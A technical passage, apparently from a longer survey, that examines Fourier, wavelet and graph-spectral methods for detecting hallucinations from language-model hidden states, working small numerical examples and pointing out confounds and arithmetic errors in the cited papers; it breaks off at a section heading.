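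The same paper suggests how a layer sum could predict errors without any oscillation. Over the last quarter of the layers, the length of the hidden state correlated with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The rank correlations ran from 0.52 for LLaMA3-8B to 0.67 for Qwen3-14B. If the Nyquist component is strongest in every coordinate, the length of HSAD's feature vector equals the length of the layer-summed state, so the classifier could detect some of the model's uncertainty from length alone. Length is unlikely to explain all of HSAD's performance, because perplexity also reflects the model's uncertainty and did far worse than HSAD in Li and colleagues' comparison. The classifier also receives thousands of separate coordinates, which contain more information than their overall length.

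The size of the hidden state could also explain an experiment in the Chinese paper. Li and colleagues masked coordinates with large spectral amplitudes while a model was writing. The model then failed questions it had previously answered correctly, or switched from mostly Chinese to English. They conclude that these spectral features encode language style, consistency and reasoning. But if spectral amplitude mostly measures the size of the hidden state, they removed some of the model's largest activations, and we'd expect that to disrupt the model. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect without using a Fourier transform. When they shrank unusually long hidden states to a tenth of their length, accuracy on reasoning benchmarks fell much further than when they shrank randomly chosen ones. To support their conclusion, Li and colleagues would need a comparison with masking coordinates chosen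 for their average size, and they don't describe one.

### Drift from the first layer to the last

A large peak can also come from a coordinate that drifts steadily with depth. The DFT treats a finite sequence as one period of a pattern that repeats forever, so the first value follows the last. If the sequence ends far from where it began, this creates a jump, which can produce the peak.

Take a ramp $x_n = cn$ with $N$ values. Every step upward is $c$, except at the join, where the sequence falls from $c(N-1)$ to 0. Taking differences around the circle gives a constant $c$ plus a single spike of $-cN$ at the join. The constant contributes only to the DC component, so everything else in the spectrum comes from the spike, whose magnitude is $cN$ at every frequency. Taking differences also multiplies $X_k$ by $1 - e^{-2\pi i k/N}$, which has magnitude $2\sin(\pi k/N)$. Dividing by it gives

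$$|X_k| = \frac{cN}{2\sin(\pi k/N)} \qquad (k \neq 0)$$

The value is largest at $k = 1$, where it is close to $cN^2/2\pi$ for a long sequence. For the ramp (0, 1, 2, 3), the formula and a direct calculation both give 2.83 at $k = 1$ and 2 at $k = 2$. The ramp falls only at the join, where it goes from 3 back to 0.

HSAD's column has updates between the running sums, which halves the effect. Suppose that all 64 updates in a 32-layer model are equal and that together they raise a coordinate by 1. The lowest nonzero frequency then has magnitude $1/(2\sin(\pi/64))$, or about 10.2, wherever the coordinate starts. The Nyquist component depends heavily on the starting point:

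| Coordinate goes from | DC (discarded) | Nyquist | Lowest nonzero frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 353.5 | 351.5 | 10.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 10.2 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10.2 |

Drift is the strongest component only if the coordinate crosses zero near the middle of the layers. In this example, its starting value must be between about −0.65 and −0.33. For a coordinate that grows from zero, the Nyquist component is three times as large as the drift term.

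The interleaving also copies the drift term. The same value of 10.2 appears at $k = 63$, one step below the Nyquist frequency, so a steady increase through the network produces equal peaks near the lowest and highest frequencies. The peak at 63 therefore doesn't indicate rapid fluctuation between layers.

A drift is a real property of the answer and could well differ between true and false answers, but $h^l - h^0$ measures it directly. Signal analysts have standard ways to keep the jump between a signal's end and its start out of the spectrum, such as subtracting the trend or tapering the ends, but the HSAD papers mention neither.

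*Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues, 2026) uses wavelets to analyse changes across layers, with a more careful design. It compares how models process a word used literally ("The weight crushed the box") and metaphorically ("The news crushed her hopes"). The signal contains only the residual stream at successive layers, so there is no interleaving. The study extends the signal at both ends by repeating its first and last values, which avoids a jump, and its wavelet (a short oscillation that fades out on both sides) barely responds to constants. In five models from 124 million to 20 billion parameters, the signal's energy was spread over a wider range of scales for metaphorical words than for literal ones at some run of neighbouring layers. This suggests that the sequence of layers can carry structure that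 a sum over layers would miss, though the study did not examine hallucination.

Multiplying all of a word's updates by the same factor also leaves their measure unchanged, whereas doubling the whole column doubles HSAD's feature.

### What the peak height leaves out

Suppose a coordinate's layer sum is about +2 for hallucinated answers and −2 for correct ones. A linear probe on the sum would separate them. HSAD's feature is the magnitude, which would be about 2 in both cases, so no classifier trained on it could tell them apart. Taking the magnitude can help when errors push a coordinate far from zero in either direction, but a nonlinear probe on the signed values could learn this too.

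HSAD also discards the phase at frequencies other than Nyquist, and with it the information about which layer something happens in. For example, an attention sublayer might write a value into a coordinate and the MLP in the same layer might erase it. The magnitudes are the same whether this happens in layer 5 or layer 25, because moving a pattern along the sequence changes only the phases. A detector would need this positional information to catch a model going wrong at a particular depth.

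If the feature doesn't include which frequency was strongest, a value of 10.2 could come from a hidden state that drifts through zero in one answer and from a small, steady hidden state in another, and the classifier has to treat the two cases alike.

### Dependence on the coordinates

The features also depend on the choice of axes for the hidden state. If a state with two coordinates has Nyquist components (4, 0) and lowest-frequency components (0, 3), HSAD's features are 4, from the Nyquist frequency, and 3, from the lowest frequency. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the Nyquist magnitudes to 2.83 and 2.83, and the lowest-frequency magnitudes to 2.12 and 2.12. Both features are then 2.83, and both come from the Nyquist frequency.

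We could apply a rotation like this to the entire residual stream, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that assigns the same probabilities to every text but has different HSAD features. This works for both models in the HSAD tests because they use a normalization called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by a multiple of its length, and rotation preserves length. A linear probe would give the same score if we rotated its weights along with the states.

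The original axes aren't completely arbitrary, though. Trained models develop outliers in the residual stream, which Figliolia and Millidge list among the known pathologies of standard transformers, and the coordinates where they occur may be worth reading separately. Their usefulness would be an empirical fact about particular coordinates in particular models, unrelated to frequency. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoid raw coordinates by projecting every update onto one direction, the average difference between metaphorical and literal processing. For hallucination, the equivalent would be a direction learned from labelled answers, which is close to what a linear probe finds.

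### Measurements that would settle it

Neither HSAD paper reports which frequency is strongest in real activations. The only later comparison to list an HSAD score, by Khazem, takes it from earlier work without replicating it, so it adds no evidence on this point. Anyone could measure the strongest frequency using the open weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B.

The simplest measurement is a histogram of the value of $k$ at which the peak occurs, taken over every answer and coordinate. If nearly all the peaks are at $k = 64$ in the LLaMA model, HSAD is a detector based on layer sums. If many are at 1 or 63, drift matters too. The histogram should weight coordinates by how much the classifier relies on them, because HSAD's training pushes many weights toward zero and a small minority of coordinates could determine most of the classifier's output.

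Shuffling the layers would test whether their order contributes to detection. The shuffle has to keep each layer's four rows together and use the same new order for every answer. Scattering all 128 rows individually would also break up the alternation, so a lower score could mean that the features had lost the layer sum rather than that order matters. Shuffling whole layers leaves the Nyquist component identical and changes only the order-dependent terms. If AUROC stayed the same after retraining, that would mean the detector does not use layer order.

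A third measurement uses only the layer outputs $h^1, \ldots, h^l$. Without interleaved updates, the Nyquist component no longer copies the DC component, so dropping DC removes the layer sum. If detection gets worse and recovers once DC is restored, the useful signal was the sum. Li and colleagues' comparison of vector types covers half of this test. The advantage they found for using all four types could come from the layer sum. HSAD discards this sum when it uses layer outputs alone, but the Nyquist component restores it when the stack includes the updates.

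The same researcher could skip the transform and train the classifier on $\left|\sum_j (2h^{j-1} + a^j)\right|$, then on the same sum with its sign. If the unsigned sum matches HSAD's scores, the FFT adds nothing useful beyond that sum. If the signed sum does better, taking magnitudes was reducing the detector's accuracy. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) already uses similar features as a simple baseline, averaging the hidden states over all layers and tokens and feeding the result to a small network.

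## What does a frequency transform along the tokens measure?

Tokens make a more natural time axis than layers do because a model writes its answer one token after another. A frequency along the tokens corresponds to a length of text. A coordinate of the hidden state that rises and falls once every eight tokens varies on roughly the scale of a clause, while one that takes two hundred tokens varies on a scale closer to a paragraph.

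Answers vary in length, whereas a model's number of layers is fixed. The term at $k = 5$ has a period of 10 tokens in a 50-token answer and 40 tokens in a 200-token answer. To compare the two answers, a detector has to use cycles per token, $k/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, instead of the index $k$.

### Filtering BERT by length of text

The best early demonstration had nothing to do with hallucination. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, worked with BERT, which reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in masked words. They took each of the 768 coordinates of its token vectors as a sequence along the text and applied the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the DFT that gives real numbers:

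$$C_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{\pi k\,(2n+1)}{2N}$$

They then set every term outside a chosen band to zero, transformed back, and trained a probe on the filtered vectors. The probes had three tasks: naming a word's part of speech, naming what an utterance in a phone conversation was doing (apologizing, hedging and so on), and naming the newsgroup that a document came from. The bands, for inputs of 512 tokens, were:

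| Band | DCT terms | Intended scale | Period in the paper (tokens) | Period from the formula (tokens) | Best band for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | word | 1–2 | 2–8 | part of speech |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | clause | 2–8 | 8–30 | |
| Mid | 9–33 | sentence | 8–32 | 31–114 | speech act |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | paragraph | 32–256 | 128–512 | |
| Low | 0–1 | document | 256 and up | 1,024 and up | topic |

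The two columns of periods disagree because the paper has an arithmetic error. Over $N$ tokens the cosine's argument grows by $\pi k$, which is $k/2$ cycles, so the period is $2N/k$. Tamkin and colleagues count $2k$ cycles and get periods four times too short. A period of one token is impossible, since the fastest oscillation in a sequence takes two tokens. The error doesn't affect the experiment, because the filters use the indices, not the periods, but the "word" band actually includes patterns up to eight tokens long.

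The high band did better than any other band on parts of speech, but worse than the unfiltered vectors. The low band did much better than the unfiltered vectors on topics. It keeps only the average and half a wave, so every filtered vector is close to the average over the whole document, which helps a probe that predicts the topic from a single token. Averaging the vectors would have worked about as well. The speech-act result, where the middle band matched the unfiltered vectors, is better evidence that a band can isolate a particular kind of information.

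Tamkin and colleagues also built the filters into the model. They split BERT's 768 output coordinates into five groups, assigned each group one frequency band, and continued training for 50,000 steps. The control was an ordinary BERT trained for the same time. Topic accuracy rose from 32.2% to 51.0% and speech-act accuracy from 47.1% to 54.0%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.4%.

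So frequency along the tokens sorts information by how much text it spans. It's less clear where on the spectrum a hallucination would fall, because a wrong year takes up one or two tokens, while an invented biography can fill the entire answer.

### What the two ends of the spectrum contain

A decomposition by Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, helps with the low end. They write the hidden state of text $c$ at position $t$ as

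$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\text{pos}_t$ the average effect of the position, $\text{ctx}_c$ the average effect of the text, and the last term whatever remains. Within one text, $\mu$ and $\text{ctx}_c$ are the same at every token, so they contribute only to the DC component. Song and Zhong found that the $\text{ctx}_c$ vectors cluster by topic. Dropping the DC component therefore removes most of the topic, which is useful if we don't want a detector that has merely learned which subjects the model is bad at.

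They also found that $\text{pos}_t$ traces a smooth curve, often a spiral, so it should appear mainly at the lowest frequencies. Because $\text{pos}_t$ is the same for every text, it can't distinguish a true answer from a false one of the same length, though it could distinguish a long answer from a short one.

Much of the high-frequency energy comes from consecutive tokens being different words. *Fourier Transformer* (2023) computed the average spectrum at different layers of RoBERTa. The spectrum of the word embeddings, before the first layer, was nearly flat apart from a few low-frequency spikes, and neighbouring hidden states were more similar in deeper layers. In models that write out their reasoning, *Chaos in reason* (2026) found strong high-frequency fluctuation from token to token, and attributed it to each hidden state mostly encoding information local to its own token. The two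 findings are compatible, since neighbouring states can become more alike with depth and still differ a lot.

The embedding layer would also make a good control for a detector. Its spectrum depends only on the wording, so a detector that works equally well on that layer is detecting a pattern in the text and doesn't need the model's hidden states.

### High-frequency share and spectral entropy

Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, define two summaries of a token-axis spectrum, which they use as controls for graph-based measures. They scale the DCT so that it preserves total energy. Let $c_k$ be the vector of scaled DCT terms at frequency $k$, with one entry per coordinate, and let $p_k$ be that frequency's share of the energy:

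$$p_k = \frac{\lVert c_k\rVert^2}{\sum_{r=0}^{N-1}\lVert c_r\rVert^2}$$

The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share in the upper half of the spectrum, and the spectral entropy (SE) measures how evenly the energy is spread:

$$\text{HFER} = \sum_{k=\lfloor N/2\rfloor}^{N-1} p_k, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} p_k \log p_k$$

Exponentiating SE gives an effective number of frequencies. It is 1 if a single frequency has all the energy and $N$ if every frequency has an equal share.

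For the sequence (1, 3, 2, 6), the four energies are 36, 8.97, 1 and 4.03, which add up to 50. HFER is 5.03/50, or 0.10, and the effective number of frequencies is 2.3. Adding 10 to every value gives (11, 13, 12, 16). The sequence fluctuates the same way, but the first energy rises from 36 to 676, so HFER falls to 0.007 and the effective number of frequencies to 1.1.

This happens because Bao and colleagues leave the zero-frequency term in the totals, so their HFER partly measures how large the average hidden state is compared with its fluctuations. Without that term, HFER would be 0.36 for both sequences. These measures do have one advantage over HSAD's features. They add up squared values over all coordinates, so rotating the axes of the hidden state doesn't change them.

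The experiments used lists of three-digit numbers separated by commas, which Llama-3.2-3B processed as text. Some lists were constant, some repeated with a cycle of 2 to 64 numbers, and some were chaotic. At lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens, the two token-axis measures broadly followed the complexity of the list, but they separated the types less well than the graph versions did. At every length, lists with a two-number cycle had a higher HFER than lists with longer cycles. Bao and colleagues attribute this to rapid alternation in the text. The cutoff may also matter, because a two-number cycle repeats every four tokens when the commas are included, which matches the lowest frequency counted as high.

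Although none of this work involved hallucination, it shows that a token-axis spectrum changes with the layout of the text. An answer written as a list could therefore have a different HFER from the same answer written as a sentence.

### Variance and step size

Two identities tie the Fourier spectrum to statistics that need no transform. The first restates the earlier result that the energy without the DC component is the sum of squared deviations from the mean:

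$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}|X_k|^2 = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1}(x_n - \bar{x})^2 = N\,\text{Var}(x)$$

so this energy is the sequence length times the variance.

The second concerns the step from one token to the next. Moving a sequence along by one place, with the first value wrapping around to the end, multiplies $X_k$ by $e^{2\pi i k/N}$. The sequence of differences $x_{n+1} - x_n$ therefore has the transform $(e^{2\pi i k/N} - 1)X_k$, and the squared magnitude of the factor in brackets is $4\sin^2(\pi k/N)$. Applying Parseval's identity to the differences gives

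$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}(x_{n+1} - x_n)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} 4\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi k}{N}\right)|X_k|^2, \qquad x_N = x_0$$

For (1, 3, 2, 6), the steps are 2, −1, 4 and −5, where the last step returns to the start. Their squares add up to 46. On the right-hand side, the energies 10, 36 and 10 have weights 2, 4 and 2, which gives 184/4 = 46. The rearranged sequence (1, 2, 3, 6) has the same variance, but its squared steps add up to only 36. For hidden states, we sum both identities over the coordinates, and the squared steps become squared distances between consecutive vectors.

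Dividing the second identity by the first gives an energy-weighted average of $4\sin^2(\pi k/N)$ over the frequencies. This average is near 0 for a slow drift, 4 for strict alternation, and about 2 for a long sequence in random order. Our two examples give 3.3 and 2.6. One subtraction per token is therefore enough for an overall measure of how much of the variation is fast.

A full spectrum adds only how the energy is distributed around that average. Suppose one coordinate oscillates with a period of four tokens, and another has half its energy in a very slow drift and half in alternation from token to token. Both have an average weight of about 2. If they also have the same variance, the spectrum can distinguish them, but variance and step size can't. A spectral detector is useful if true and false answers differ in this way. To show that they do, it has to outperform variance and step size.

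The wrap-around step can add a lot to the total, contributing 25 of the 46 in the first example. The cosine transform avoids this step. Using the scaled DCT terms $c_k$ with weights $4\sin^2(\pi k/2N)$ gives the sum of the three real steps alone, which is 4 + 1 + 16 = 21. The difference might matter in a ten-token answer, but it hardly matters in a two-thousand-token one.

### A spectral detector that measures variance

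Unlike the hallucination detectors, *SpecDetect* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges whether a person or a machine wrote a finished text. Its signal is the sequence of log-probabilities that a language model assigns to the text's tokens, rather than hidden states. After trying features from the DFT of the whole sequence and of short stretches of it, Luo, Zhang and colleagues settled on a single feature, the total energy of the DFT, so the first identity applies directly to the score. Human writing had higher total energy.

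In August 2026 an overlapping team explained why. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, subtract the mean from each sequence and apply Parseval's identity. The expected energy gap is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{\mathcal{E}}_H] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{\mathcal{E}}_{AI}] = N\left(\sigma_H^2 - \sigma_{AI}^2\right)$$

where $H$ stands for human text and $AI$ for machine text. To account for the variances, they divide tokens into a likely "head" and an unlikely "tail". If a share $\gamma$ of the tokens comes from the tail, the variance is

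$$\sigma^2 = (1-\gamma)\,\sigma_{\text{head}}^2 + \gamma\,\sigma_{\text{tail}}^2 + \gamma(1-\gamma)\left(\mu_{\text{tail}} - \mu_{\text{head}}\right)^2$$

People choose tail words more often than models do. If the log-probabilities of tail tokens are on average 5 lower than those of other tokens, increasing $\gamma$ from 8% to 12% raises the last term from 1.84 to 2.64.

Like any total energy, this score doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so the August paper's talk of a text's "rhythm" doesn't fit it. Variance may well be a good feature for this job, though, and the paper's correlations suggest that it captures something the average log-probability misses.

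Luo and colleagues also cut their samples to between 30 and 150 words and found that SpecDetect was weak at 30, where a text may contain too few unlikely words for a stable estimate. On single sentences from a dataset of human openings with machine continuations, SpecDetect had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.91 for the plain average log-probability. At sampling temperatures above 1.2, machine text can become more variable than human text, and the ranking can reverse.

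Their main tests paired human and machine texts of matched length. A hallucination detector would usually have to compare texts of different lengths, and total energy grows with the length $N$ even if the variance stays constant, so the detector would at least need to divide the energy by $N$.

### Steps between tokens in right and wrong reasoning

Step size in actual hidden states is the subject of a May 2026 study by two researchers at Hitachi. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure two distances at every point of the grid of tokens and layers:

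$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_{t-1}^{\ell}\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_t^{\ell-1}\rVert$$

They first compared correct and wrong answers from Qwen3-0.6B, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't trained to do so. In the Qwen model, correct answers had larger steps between tokens than wrong ones over a broad range of upper layers, mostly near the end of the text. Their steps between layers were also larger, but only at a few depths. In the Llama model, correct and wrong answers differed little in either kind of step.

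Their score, StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), combines the two distances. For each token it averages the time steps over the layers, with more weight on layers where the state has just changed a lot:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W[t,\ell]\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell], \qquad W[t,\ell] \propto e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell]/\tau}$$

with $\tau = 1$ in the main tests. The exponential is steep. If one layer changes the state by 50 and another by 40, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight, so for many tokens StALT may be the time step at a single layer.

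The AUROCs below are for MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems. A high score here is supposed to indicate a *correct* answer, whereas in most hallucination detectors it indicates a hallucination.

| Model | Mean token step | Mean layer step | StALT | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
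| SmolLM3-3B | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The mean token step needs no labels, training or Fourier transform, and it does reasonably well in the three Qwen3 models. In the last two models, which are not reasoning models, its AUROC falls below 0.5, so wrong answers tend to have larger steps. The same reversal occurs on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, where its AUROC is between 0.79 and 0.82 in the Qwen3 models but 0.33 and 0.39 in the last two. A detector that assumes rapid change in the hidden states indicates an error would therefore work on some models but rank answers the wrong way round on others.

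Token count predicts correctness as well as StALT or better in most rows, because these models tend to write less when they answer correctly. Furuya and Tanimura therefore sorted answers by length for one model on one dataset, Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, and found that StALT still predicted correctness among answers of similar length.

For detecting hallucination, a bigger problem is that the signal varies by subject. On a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between right and wrong answers was largest in subjects such as mathematics and physics and much smaller in history and law. Factual hallucination is mostly a failure of recall, so the signal is weakest where a hallucination detector would need it. In another experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on worked solutions slightly improved accuracy while StALT steadily fell, which suggests that step size reflects how the model arrives at an answer more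 than whether the answer is right.

The distances also mix the frequency of the variation with its size, which the identities separate. A token step can be large because the states alternate quickly, or because the vectors are long and vary more overall. Dividing the mean squared step by the variance would isolate the effect of frequency. If the raw step predicted correctness and this ratio didn't, the useful signal would be the size of the variation, not its frequency.

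### Short windows and wavelets

A DFT of the whole answer gives no direct indication of where anything happened. If one token's value is higher than it would otherwise be by an amount $a$, that adds a term of magnitude $a$ at every frequency, and only the phases record the position. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) deals with this by transforming one stretch of tokens at a time. In notation close to that of *Towards Signal Processing In Large Language Models* (2024),

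$$X_m(\omega) = \sum_n w(n-m)\,x_n\,e^{-i\omega n}$$

where $w$ is a window that is zero outside a short interval and $m$ is its position. The result is a grid of energies by position and frequency.

Localization could help detect a single wrong detail. Suppose a coordinate fluctuates at random with standard deviation $\sigma$, and one false date pushes it up by $3\sigma$. That adds about $9\sigma^2$ to the energy. Over fifty tokens, the energy without the DC component varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $10\sigma^2$, so the spike adds less than one standard deviation and is hard to detect. In a ten-token window, the standard deviation is only about $4\sigma^2$, so the spike adds about two. But searching many windows produces more false alarms, and a moving variance would find the same spike, because the energy in a window without the DC component is its length times its variance.

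*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tests whether the first false token in a hallucinated passage is as detectable as the tokens that follow from it. It uses AUROC to measure how well signals such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities distinguish tokens at each position in the passage from ordinary tokens. If most of the evidence is in one token, detection would benefit from fine resolution, and a sum of oscillations would be an awkward way to represent that evidence.

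*Poolformer* (2025) describes the basic trade-off that a longer window separates frequencies better but locates events less precisely. A 32-token window has frequencies spaced 1/32 of a cycle per token apart, which is too coarse to separate a pattern that repeats every 8 tokens from one that repeats every 10. Separating them takes about 40 tokens. Each window also has a jump from its end to its start, the same problem that drift causes across layers. Tapering suppresses the jump, but in a ten-token window it also discounts a good part of the data.

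Overlapping windows can also make a trajectory look smoother than it is. *Chaos in reason* reports that sliding windows reduce the fast fluctuation in hidden states and bring the trajectory closer to the model's full state. But two neighbouring ten-token windows share nine tokens, so they would resemble each other even if the tokens were unrelated.

A wavelet transform, which Chakrabarti and colleagues used across layers, uses wide wavelets for slow changes and narrow ones for fast changes, while the STFT has one fixed window size (*Harnessing Vision Models for Time Series Analysis*, 2025). The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, compares neighbouring blocks. On (1, 3, 2, 6), it gives an overall level with energy 36, a difference between the two halves with energy 4, and differences within the first and second halves with energies 2 and 8. These add up to 50, as before, but we can now see that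 most of the fast change is in the second half.

Nobody seems to have published a hallucination detector that applies the STFT or wavelets to hidden states along the tokens. Tamkin and colleagues mentioned wavelets as future work in 2020, but later researchers mostly used these tools for other purposes. *Towards Signal Processing In Large Language Models* builds a bank of short-time filters into a language model, restricted to past tokens so that the model can still generate text. *From Attention to Atoms* (2025) trains a model partly by matching short-time spectra, and *WNet* (2026) replaces attention with a wavelet step that splits hidden states along the text into one smooth band and several bands of detail. In *Beyond Position*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2024) argue that the attention heads of some transformers come to act like wavelets during training, handling several scales at once.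 The closest detector is *WaveDetect*, by Liu, Qin and colleagues, but it detects machine-written text and analyses the output rather than hidden states.

Short answers may be one reason for the gap. Many benchmark questions have answers of a few tokens, such as a name or a year, which leaves very little to transform. A ten-token answer has five distinct nonzero frequencies, but a three-token answer has only one, so the variance determines its energy and the spectrum adds no further information. Even detectors that don't use oscillations need some text to work with. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) reports that one of these, EigenTrack, which follows the singular values of hidden states in a sliding window, improved most between 8 and 16 generated tokens and levelled off after 32. A token-axis Fourier detector would probably need at least as many tokens, and more if the pattern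 it relies on spans a sentence.

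## What do graph and singular-value spectra add?

The eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix don't depend on the order of the tokens, as a Fourier transform does. The matrix may record which tokens attend to each other or hold the hidden states of an answer. A detector can therefore use either spectrum without measuring how an answer changes from token to token.

### Graph frequencies

At each layer, attention gives every token a set of weights on itself and the tokens before it, and these weights add up to 1. Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treats the weights as links in a network of tokens. Attention only runs backwards through the text, but the method needs links without a direction. Noël therefore averages each attention matrix $A$ with its transpose, averages over the attention heads to get $W$, and forms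 the graph Laplacian

$$L = D - W$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of $W$.

Let $x$ be the values of one hidden-state coordinate at the $N$ tokens. The eigenvectors $u_m$ of $L$ replace the sine waves of the DFT, the eigenvalues $\lambda_m$ replace the frequencies, and $\hat{x}_m = u_m \cdot x$ replaces the Fourier term. An identity explains why large eigenvalues count as high frequencies:

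$$x^\top L x = \lambda_1\hat{x}_1^2 + \cdots + \lambda_N\hat{x}_N^2$$

The left side also equals the sum of the squared differences between all pairs of tokens, each weighted by the strength of the pair's link. A component with a large eigenvalue therefore varies a lot between tokens that attend strongly to each other.

Take three tokens, where the second puts a weight of 0.4 on the first, the third puts 0.4 on the second, and the rest of each token's attention goes to itself. Attention to oneself cancels out of $L$, and averaging with the transpose halves the links to 0.2:

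$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 & 0 \\ -0.2 & 0.4 & -0.2 \\ 0 & -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Pattern | Energy of (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | constant | 12 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0, −1)/√2 | drift from one end to the other | 2 |
| 0.6 | (1, −2, 1)/√6 | alternation between neighbours | 0 |

HFER is the high-frequency share of the energy. It is 0 for the signal (1, 2, 3) if only the last row counts as high-frequency. The smoothness index is $x^\top L x / x^\top x$, which here is 0.4/14, or about 0.03. Despite the name, a larger value means a rougher signal. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue, here 0.2, and measures how well connected the network is. It would be 0 if one token had no links to the others, and 0.6 if all three pairs had links of 0.2.

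If the third token's 0.4 goes to the first token instead of the second, the eigenvalues stay the same, but the energies become 12, 0.5 and 1.5. HFER rises to 0.11 and the smoothness index to 0.07, although the hidden states and their order haven't changed. The signal is rougher because the first and third tokens, which differ most, are now linked directly.

A graph spectrum can compare a token with the tokens it draws information from through attention, wherever they are in the text. The attention links seem to help, since the graph measures did better than the cosine transform on the number lists of Bao and colleagues. The hidden states of real answers have thousands of coordinates, and the graph measures add up energy over all of them.

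### A detector based on connectivity

Noël computed the measures for factual and false statements in three small models (DistilGPT-2, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium). Logical errors, such as "Two plus two equals seven", raised HFER in the last layer from 0.12–0.14 to 0.20–0.22. Noël calls the differences significant, but the plots show only three runs per group. With groups that small, the largest reported HFER effect, 1.2 standard deviations, gives a t statistic of about 1.8 at most, below the value of about 2.8 needed for significance at the 5% level.

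Semantic errors, where a statement is coherent but wrong, changed the spectral measures much less. Noël acknowledges that their HFER, spectral entropy and smoothness often stay within the normal variation of factual statements. This is a serious limitation because a hallucination detector mainly has to catch plausible false statements. The remaining sign was a slightly higher Fiedler value in the last layer, 0.79 to 0.83 instead of 0.76 to 0.77.

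The framework's detector uses only that sign. It takes the Fiedler value $f$ of the last layer, standardizes it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of factual statements, and flags a statement when

$$\frac{f - \mu}{\sigma} > \tau_d$$

where $\tau_d$ is a threshold for the subject domain $d$. The formula contains no hidden states, so the detector doesn't use the graph frequencies of anything. It measures how well attention connects the tokens.

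On 80 samples, 50 factual and 30 hallucinated, the detector classified 71 correctly (88.75%). A perplexity baseline got 60 right (75%), and calling everything factual would get 50. But Noël optimized the thresholds separately for each domain and doesn't say how many domains there were or whether the tuning used separate data. If it didn't, the tuning could have inflated the accuracy considerably, because there are so few samples. Suppose a domain has three factual and two hallucinated statements, and the scores are pure noise. Choosing the best cutoff after seeing the labels gives an average accuracy of 72%, compared with 60% for calling everything factual.

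The direction of the effect also changes between models. In Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, semantic errors lowered the Fiedler value (from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B). The detector flags high values, so on these models it would tend to flag the true statements. *Geometry of Reason* (2026), also by Noël, examines mathematical proofs in seven models and finds higher Fiedler values for valid proofs than for invalid ones, which is also the opposite of the GPT-2 result. It reports negative smoothness for some invalid proofs, but the 2025 paper's smoothness index can't be negative, so the two papers must define smoothness differently.

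The 2025 paper's formula also can't produce its reported Fiedler values of 0.76 and above. The last token of a text receives no attention from later tokens, so after the averaging its links to other tokens add up to at most one half. For a text of $N$ tokens, a standard inequality caps the Fiedler value at $N/(N-1)$ times that sum, which is at most 0.75 for three tokens and about 0.56 for ten. Noël may have used a normalized Laplacian, which rescales each link by the totals of the tokens it joins. Bao and colleagues list a normalized Fiedler value among the measures they adapted from the later paper.

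The curve that Noël calls an "energy mountain" in the 2025 paper may come from changes in the length of the hidden states rather than from graph structure. It shows the total of $x^\top L x$ over all coordinates, which starts near 10,000, climbs to between 2 and 9 million in the middle layers, and falls to about 100,000 at the output. This total grows with the square of the hidden states' length, so hidden states that get longer with depth, followed by the model's final normalization, could produce the same curve even if the attention links stayed fixed.

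### Eigenvalues of attention alone

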